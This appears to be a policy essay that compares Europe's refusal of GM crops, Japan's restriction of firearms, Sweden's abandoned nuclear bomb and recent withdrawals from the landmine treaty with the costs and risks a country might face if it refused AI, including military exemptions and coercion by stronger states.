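In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It would also stop developing crops meant only for Europe and cut 140 European jobs. BASF said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. One of the crops it abandoned was Amflora, a potato bred for industrial starch. The EU had approved Amflora only in 2010, after a process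 that took more than 13 years.

BASF did not leave Europe altogether, as it kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. Its customers were in the United States, so it might have moved some of the work there even if Europe had been neutral. But companies that stay in a market where they cannot sell usually have other work to do there, and BASF's decision to drop the products aimed at Europe is hard to explain without the refusal. The refusal probably displaced a substantial amount of work, although nobody has calculated a leakage rate. Europe discouraged the crops by restricting where farmers could grow them, and it also lost scientists.

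### A partial reversal on gene editing

Newer techniques such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes precisely without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants made with these techniques fell under the existing GM rules, which Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls "investment-choking".

The European Parliament approved different rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. They entered into force on 16 July, but most will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as category 1. Developers will be able to sell these much like ordinary plants, with a label required only on the seed. Plants with more extensive changes will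 count as category 2. These will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and full labelling, and member states will be able to forbid farmers to grow them.

Crops that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change (European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026)). Those are the two traits that made GM crops successful in the Americas. Europe has therefore relaxed its rules mostly for other crops, such as those that resist drought or disease.

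Six states voted against the new rules and three abstained, according to records from the Council of the EU, where national governments vote. One of the six was Slovakia, which had not used its right to ban GM growing in 2015. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, reports that Slovakia has now asked the EU's highest court to annul the regulation and that a group of German organic breeders has brought a separate case. Even if both cases fail, almost 30 years will have passed between the original halt and the first sales under the lighter rules.

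### Who paid for the refusal

Critics of Europe's policy point to what farmers elsewhere gained. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often have fewer other ways to control pests. If Europe's example delayed adoption there, the people it harmed most were much poorer than the Europeans who chose the policy.

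In *The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income* (2011), Julian Park and colleagues estimated that the refusal cost Europe's own farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year in lost income. Even the higher figure was about a quarter of 1 per cent of EU farm output, which was then worth nearly €400 billion a year.

Defenders consider that a small sacrifice for letting people avoid food they do not want. They also doubt that Europe fell behind. Jack Heinemann and colleagues found in *Sustainability and Innovation in Staple Crop Production in the US Midwest* (2014) that maize yields in Western Europe, where farmers grew almost no GM maize, had kept pace with those in the American Midwest. Differences in climate, subsidies and farming methods make the comparison uncertain, but it should have revealed any large European disadvantage.

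Spain is another test, because farmers there may choose to plant GM maize. The GM maize area in Spain and Portugal fell by two thirds between 2013 and 2023, to about 46,000 hectares, according to Non-GMO Report (2024), though Spain's has since partly recovered. A Catalan farmers' union organiser told the magazine that GM seed costs more and sometimes controls the pest less well than promised. Guerrero gives other reasons, including water shortages and the higher price that food companies pay for conventional maize. She also calls MON810, the GM variety available to Spanish farmers, obsolete. It dates from the 1990s, so their lack of enthusiasm for it is weak evidence of how they would view the newer varieties that the EU never let them plant.

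The refusal therefore cost Europe little, partly because Europe kept importing GM feed. Refusing GM soy as well would have cost far more. The losses in poor countries are harder to measure and could be much larger, but Europe caused only part of them.

### Why AI services would spread differently

Customs officers can sample a shipload of maize and a laboratory can detect modified genes in it, which is how Europe's rules reached farmers in Canada. An AI service crosses the border as data, and the work it helps to produce usually carries no reliable trace of AI. A European buyer could require an Indian firm to write software without AI, but could not test the finished program for AI use the way a laboratory tests flax for modified genes.

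Farmers also find it hard to serve both buyers who accept GM crops and buyers who refuse them. Pollen drifts, seeds mix in trucks and silos, and keeping GM and ordinary grain apart costs money, so one important customer's refusal can determine what a whole region plants. A software company, by contrast, can use AI for its American clients and leave it out for its European ones, so a country's refusal of AI should put less pressure on exporters to give up the technology altogether.

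The pressure could be stronger where buyers can inspect a supplier's records as well as its product. Banks, hospitals and carmakers already audit their suppliers, and the EU's AI Act applies to some foreign companies when the output of their AI systems is used in Europe. An African call centre with one large European client might then avoid AI for all its customers for fear of losing that client, just as African governments hesitated over GM maize for fear of losing European buyers. As with the maize, the fear could be out of proportion to the business at risk.

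Research and imports offer closer parallels. An AI laboratory that cannot sell its product at home has the same reason to move as BASF had, and moving would be easier because it has fewer physical facilities to leave behind. A country could also forbid the training of AI models while its companies rent foreign ones, much as Europe restricts the growing of GM crops but imports GM soy. It would then face the problem that the Commission studied in 2007, but more often, because AI developers replace their models every few months, while seed companies introduce a new soybean every few years. A regulator that had to approve each version would soon delay products its own economy relied on.

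## States that gave up weapons: Japan, Sweden and the landmine treaty

Refusing GM crops cost Europe some farm income but did not make it easier to attack. When a state gives up a weapon that others keep, a rival may use that advantage to threaten or invade it. Japan restricted firearms from the seventeenth century, and American warships eventually forced it to open its ports. Sweden abandoned a nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s and was not attacked. Most of the world's states have renounced anti-personnel landmines since 1997, but five of them have reversed that decision.

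### Did Japan give up the gun?

European-style guns reached Japan in 1543, brought by Portuguese travellers according to the traditional account. Japanese smiths were soon making their own, and armies used them heavily in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa family to power in 1603. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then went back to the sword and stayed almost free of guns for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

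According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin attributed Japan's move away from guns mainly to the self-interest of the samurai, the warrior class. They had spent years learning to fight with sword, spear and bow, and a peasant could learn to kill them with a gun in far less time. The government therefore took control of gunmaking and allowed very little of it.

Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) explains why Japanese historians reject this account. Villagers in the main parts of Kumamoto, one lord's territory, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. Villagers used their guns mostly against boar, deer and other animals. Lords kept registers of the guns, and villages decided whom to trust with one. Even after a large armed rebellion in 1637–38, a new lord gave back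 the weapons his predecessor had confiscated, including 324 guns.

Perrin was more accurate about production. Sakai, one of the main gunmaking towns, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by around 1700. Buyers needed official permission, and there were no wars. Japan kept its guns but had little reason to improve them, and in 1850 most were still matchlocks, which are fired with a burning cord.

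Enomoto gives political reasons for the long peace inside Japan. A shortage of guns cannot explain it, since villagers had so many. The new national government settled disputes that lords and villages had fought over, and in 1610 it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a quarrel about land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. From the 1630s the government limited foreign trade and contact to a few closely supervised channels, and no foreign power thought Japan worth a war.

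### The American ships of 1853

In July 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, with four warships, two of them driven by steam. He delivered a letter asking for trade, coal and better treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and promised to return for an answer. He came back in February 1854 with a larger fleet. Japan agreed in March to open two ports, and in 1858 it signed treaties with five Western powers that opened more ports, fixed its tariffs and let foreigners in Japan be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. The Tokugawa government fell within ten years. Japan did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911.

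Japan gave in without a battle because of the capability gap. It had no steam navy, and its coastal guns could not have protected Edo from a blockade or bombardment. But its policy on firearms caused only a small part of that gap. If Japanese smiths had kept making thousands of matchlocks a year, Perry's ships would have been just as dangerous. Japan was behind in steam engines, ironmaking and heavy guns, which depended on an industrial revolution that had reached few countries by 1853. China had never given up guns and had fought several large wars in the eighteenth century, yet Britain defeated it easily in the Opium War of 1839–42.

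Isolation probably did more damage than gun control, because it kept most Japanese from seeing how fast foreign technology was changing. Superior Western ships had left Japan vulnerable for generations, but no one used them against it until a stronger state wanted something from it. The United States became interested after it gained California in 1848 and began to plan steamship routes across the Pacific, which needed places to take on coal.

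### Sweden's unfinished bomb

Sweden began to study nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the country planned its civilian nuclear reactors so that they could also produce plutonium for weapons, and how its defence researchers designed a programme for 100 tactical bombs for use against an invading army. In 1955 the researchers concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium. Sweden was only a few years from being able to produce weapons when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and gave up the option, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). It still lacked a plant to extract the plutonium, a secure supply of heavy water for its reactors and a finished system for delivering the bombs.

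Swedish public opinion turned against the bomb while politicians delayed deciding whether to build it. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes wanted nuclear weapons and 36 per cent did not. By 1965 only 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent were against. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, led a party that was split on the question, so he kept postponing the decision. In 1958 parliament paid for research into protection against nuclear attack, which in practice also covered weapon design. The delay gave opponents time to campaign and let supporters believe they had lost nothing.

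The armed forces were divided over money. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear budget, and the air force feared that paying for the bomb would mean losing a new fighter aircraft. The United States made it cheaper for Sweden to forgo the bomb. It lowered the price of enriched uranium for civilian reactors on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons, which made Sweden's own heavy-water reactors look too expensive. It also let Sweden buy and build American missiles, and by 1960 it firmly opposed a Swedish bomb.

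### What took the bomb's place

In April 1960 the US National Security Council decided that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden, as part of a UN or NATO response. Jonter found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government of this decision. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have concluded that American nuclear weapons now protected their country, and this made it easier for them to give up their own. Sweden remained officially neutral, but a government commission reported in 1994 that the country had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war.

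Sweden also kept strong conventional forces. Men continued to do military service, the air force could operate from stretches of ordinary road, and the Swedish-built Viggen fighter entered service in 1971. An invader would have faced heavy losses even if no ally came to help.

These arrangements may have deterred a Soviet attack, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows whether Soviet leaders ever wanted to attack. An invasion of Sweden would most likely have been part of a general European war, which never happened. Giving up the bomb did not create a new gap between the two countries' arsenals, since Sweden had no nuclear weapons before or after 1968 and the Soviet Union had them throughout. By 1961 Erlander had come to believe that a Swedish bomb would make the country more vulnerable, presumably because it would give the Soviet Union a reason to strike early.

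Neighbouring Finland had no nuclear weapons and did not expect American help. The Soviet Union did not attack it either, but Finland deferred to Moscow in its foreign policy for decades. Sweden had more freedom, which suggests its forces and Western ties helped protect its independence. The Soviet Union still tested Swedish defences. In October 1981 one of its submarines, probably carrying nuclear torpedoes, ran aground near the naval base at Karlskrona.

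Ukraine's experience is a reason not to treat Sweden as typical. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it is uncertain whether keeping them would have protected it. But the assurances proved much weaker protection than Sweden's combination of armed forces and outside interest.

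Sweden joined NATO in 2024, formalising the protection it had once assumed. Some Swedes now doubt that commitment. Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025) write in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* that European leaders are reconsidering how far they can rely on American guarantees, and the columnist Johan Wennstrom has called for Sweden to revive its 1960s nuclear weapons programme. Allen (2025), in *Sweden’s Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*, reports that the head of the armed forces, Michael Claesson, said in October 2025 that there was no plan to do so. When a country gives up weapons because it relies on another's protection, doubts about that protection can reopen the decision, even half a century later.

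### Why five countries left the landmine treaty

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans states from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided using these mines.

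Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed this. Russia has the world's largest stockpile of landmines, and in 2023 it laid dense minefields along a fortified line of more than 800 kilometres that helped stop a Ukrainian offensive. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). They promised to keep obeying the laws of war, including those that protect civilians. Finland later moved to leave the treaty as well.

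| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The treaty's withdrawal rules were meant to keep states from leaving in a crisis, but they encouraged the five countries to leave before one. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality* that the five countries acted while they could still leave lawfully because they had seen what happened to Ukraine, which belongs to the treaty and needs mines but cannot withdraw during the war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which is hard to defend legally because the treaty's purpose is to restrain armies in wartime.

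The five governments have moved on to buying mines and training soldiers to use them. Lithuania planned to start production in 2026 in cooperation with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that Finland would begin training conscripts to use mines the same year. Poland stopped making mines in the mid-1980s but wants to be able to produce and stockpile them again, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025). In October 2026 Finland announced plans to buy a million Finnish-made mines for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). That is €100 per mine and about 750 mines per kilometre of Finland's border with Russia. The purchase would replace roughly the number of mines Finland had destroyed by the end of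 2015.

The Baltic states plan a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep, but would lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting began. Critics answer that mines kill civilians long after a war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 84 per cent were civilians. Some supporters of the withdrawals hope that modern self-destructing mines will reduce the danger, but Delval and Rogers note that the mechanism can fail.

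### How the refusal came apart

Russia never joined the treaty, so its absence alone cannot explain why the five countries left. Finland joined in 2012 knowing that Russia had a huge stockpile of mines, and for about thirteen years it thought it could manage without them. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's reversal to several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's own population and economy. The most important was a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. The capability gap had hardly changed, but Finland had come to think that an attack was more likely and that mines would be more useful against it.

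Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, as has Sweden, which is separated from Russia by Finland and the Baltic Sea. Norway's border is short and far to the north, and both countries can expect Finland or the sea to slow an invader. The countries that would have to do the fighting therefore seem to be the first to abandon a refusal. Those that keep it can then run into trouble. Swedish and Finnish forces train and plan together, and FOI expects Sweden's strict reading of the treaty to make this harder.

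Most members have stayed in the treaty, which still has 162. But mines are cheap, simple and useful mainly to a defender, so they are easy to readopt. The five governments were also able to leave together, so none had to face the criticism alone. A country that had kept AI out of its armed forces would be in a similar position if it saw a hostile neighbour use AI successfully in a war.

### Civilian AI laws that exempt the military

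Governments have mostly avoided that position by never applying their AI restrictions to defence. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of each member state and international law already covers the conduct of war. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, excludes AI used solely for defence, security or cipher purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts enters into force*.

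The words "exclusively" and "solely" matter because many AI models have both military and civilian uses. Under the AI Act, a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must meet the civilian rules for it. An army can still use the system, but the rules may affect whether the company offers it in Europe.

These exemptions should keep a country that refuses civilian AI from directly falling behind militarily. It could ban AI in offices and schools while its army used AI to guide drones or analyse satellite pictures. Such a ban also does little to reassure rivals, because they will see that the country's military work continues.

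Civilian targets are less well protected. An exemption for the armed forces does not cover power companies, ports and hospitals, which an attacker may target with or without a war. A sensible restriction would still let these organizations use AI to find flaws in their own software.

### Can an army be ahead of its economy?

An army with an exemption to use AI still needs a supplier. The United States relies on commercial developers. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites 2025 Defense Department awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Together they come to at most $800 million, about 0.16% of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a new frontier programme would cost. The department can pay so little because investors and civilian customers cover most of the development costs. A country without such customers would have to fund development from its defence budget,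 buy abroad or accept weaker models.

The Soviet Union is the usual example of a country with a strong army and a weak civilian economy. It sustained that army for decades by spending a far larger share of its output on defence than the United States did, so a government can make up for a weak civilian sector for a long time, at great expense. The Soviet example gives less reason to think this works in computing, where progress depended heavily on sales to ordinary buyers. By the 1980s, Soviet commanders were worried about falling behind in electronics.

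How much refusing civilian AI weakens a country's army also depends on which uses the country refuses. Norway's school rule should make almost no difference to its armed forces. India's army can test driverless trucks on its own land, but because the country has refused robotaxis, the army has no experienced Indian company to buy the trucks from. A ban on most office use of AI would do more harm, since fewer engineers would learn to build and run AI systems and fewer companies would have chips that the state could use in an emergency.

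Open-weight models are a partial solution, but an army that uses one still needs chips, electricity and people who can adapt the model to secret data. An army that rents its AI from a foreign company can be cut off, as Europeans were in June 2026. The Pentagon awards show only that the American military wants commercial models and will pay for them, not how much better it fights with them, so any estimate of the military gap that a weak civilian sector would cause is still a guess.

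### When a gap leads to coercion

The three histories fit a simple calculation by the stronger state. Let V be the value of what it wants, and p the probability that the weaker state gives in. Let C be the cost of carrying out the threat, q the probability that an outside power intervenes, and R the loss if it does. Making the threat pays if

p × V > C + q × R.

A wider capability gap raises p and lowers C, but it does not create a motive or remove a protector. Suppose V is 10, p is 0.5, C is 2, q is 0.3 and R is 20. The expected gain (pV) is 5 and the expected cost (C + qR) is 8, so the stronger state does nothing. If the gap widens until p is 0.9 and C is 1, the gain rises to 9 and the cost falls to 7, which makes a threat worth making. If the weaker state then finds a more reliable ally and q rises to 0.5, the cost rises to 11 and the threat is no longer worth making, even though the gap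 has not narrowed.

| Case | What the stronger state wanted | Outside help | Time to rearm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1853 | Ports, coal and trade | None | Decades | Coercion |
| Sweden, after 1968 | Nothing worth a wider war | Expected from the United States | A few years | No attack |
| Russia's five neighbours, 2025 | Possibly territory or influence, judging by Ukraine | NATO | Perhaps a year or two | Re-arming |

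Whether a country can correct the mistake of giving up a weapon depends on how long it needs to rearm. Japan had seven months between Perry's two visits, far too little time to build a steam navy. It built the modern army and fleet that defeated Russia in 1905 only after it had signed the treaties. The five countries near Russia could replace their mines quickly and had three years' warning from the war in Ukraine. A country is therefore likely to rearm if it sees a threat early and the weapon is cheap, but it is likely to be coerced if another country makes demands before it can rearm. Three well-known cases are not enough to estimate the probability of either outcome.

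How quickly a country that keeps AI out could rearm depends on what it gave up. If it only stopped using AI, it could buy or download good models within weeks, though its army might need years to learn to use them well. If it also lost its engineers, data centres and chip supplies, it could be as slow as Japan. Sweden kept its scientists and reactors while it debated the bomb, so for most of that time it could still have chosen to build one. A government that wants to restrict civilian AI could likewise keep a small group of people and machines working on defence.

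An ally protects such a country against other states, but not against the ally itself. Most countries without a frontier developer would look to the United States for protection, and it is also the main supplier of the best models. If the United States makes the demand, for instance over trade or technology rules, q is close to zero, because no outside power is likely to intervene for the weaker country. A war over the gap would then be very unlikely, but the United States could, much as Perry did, demand access to a market on terms it had written.
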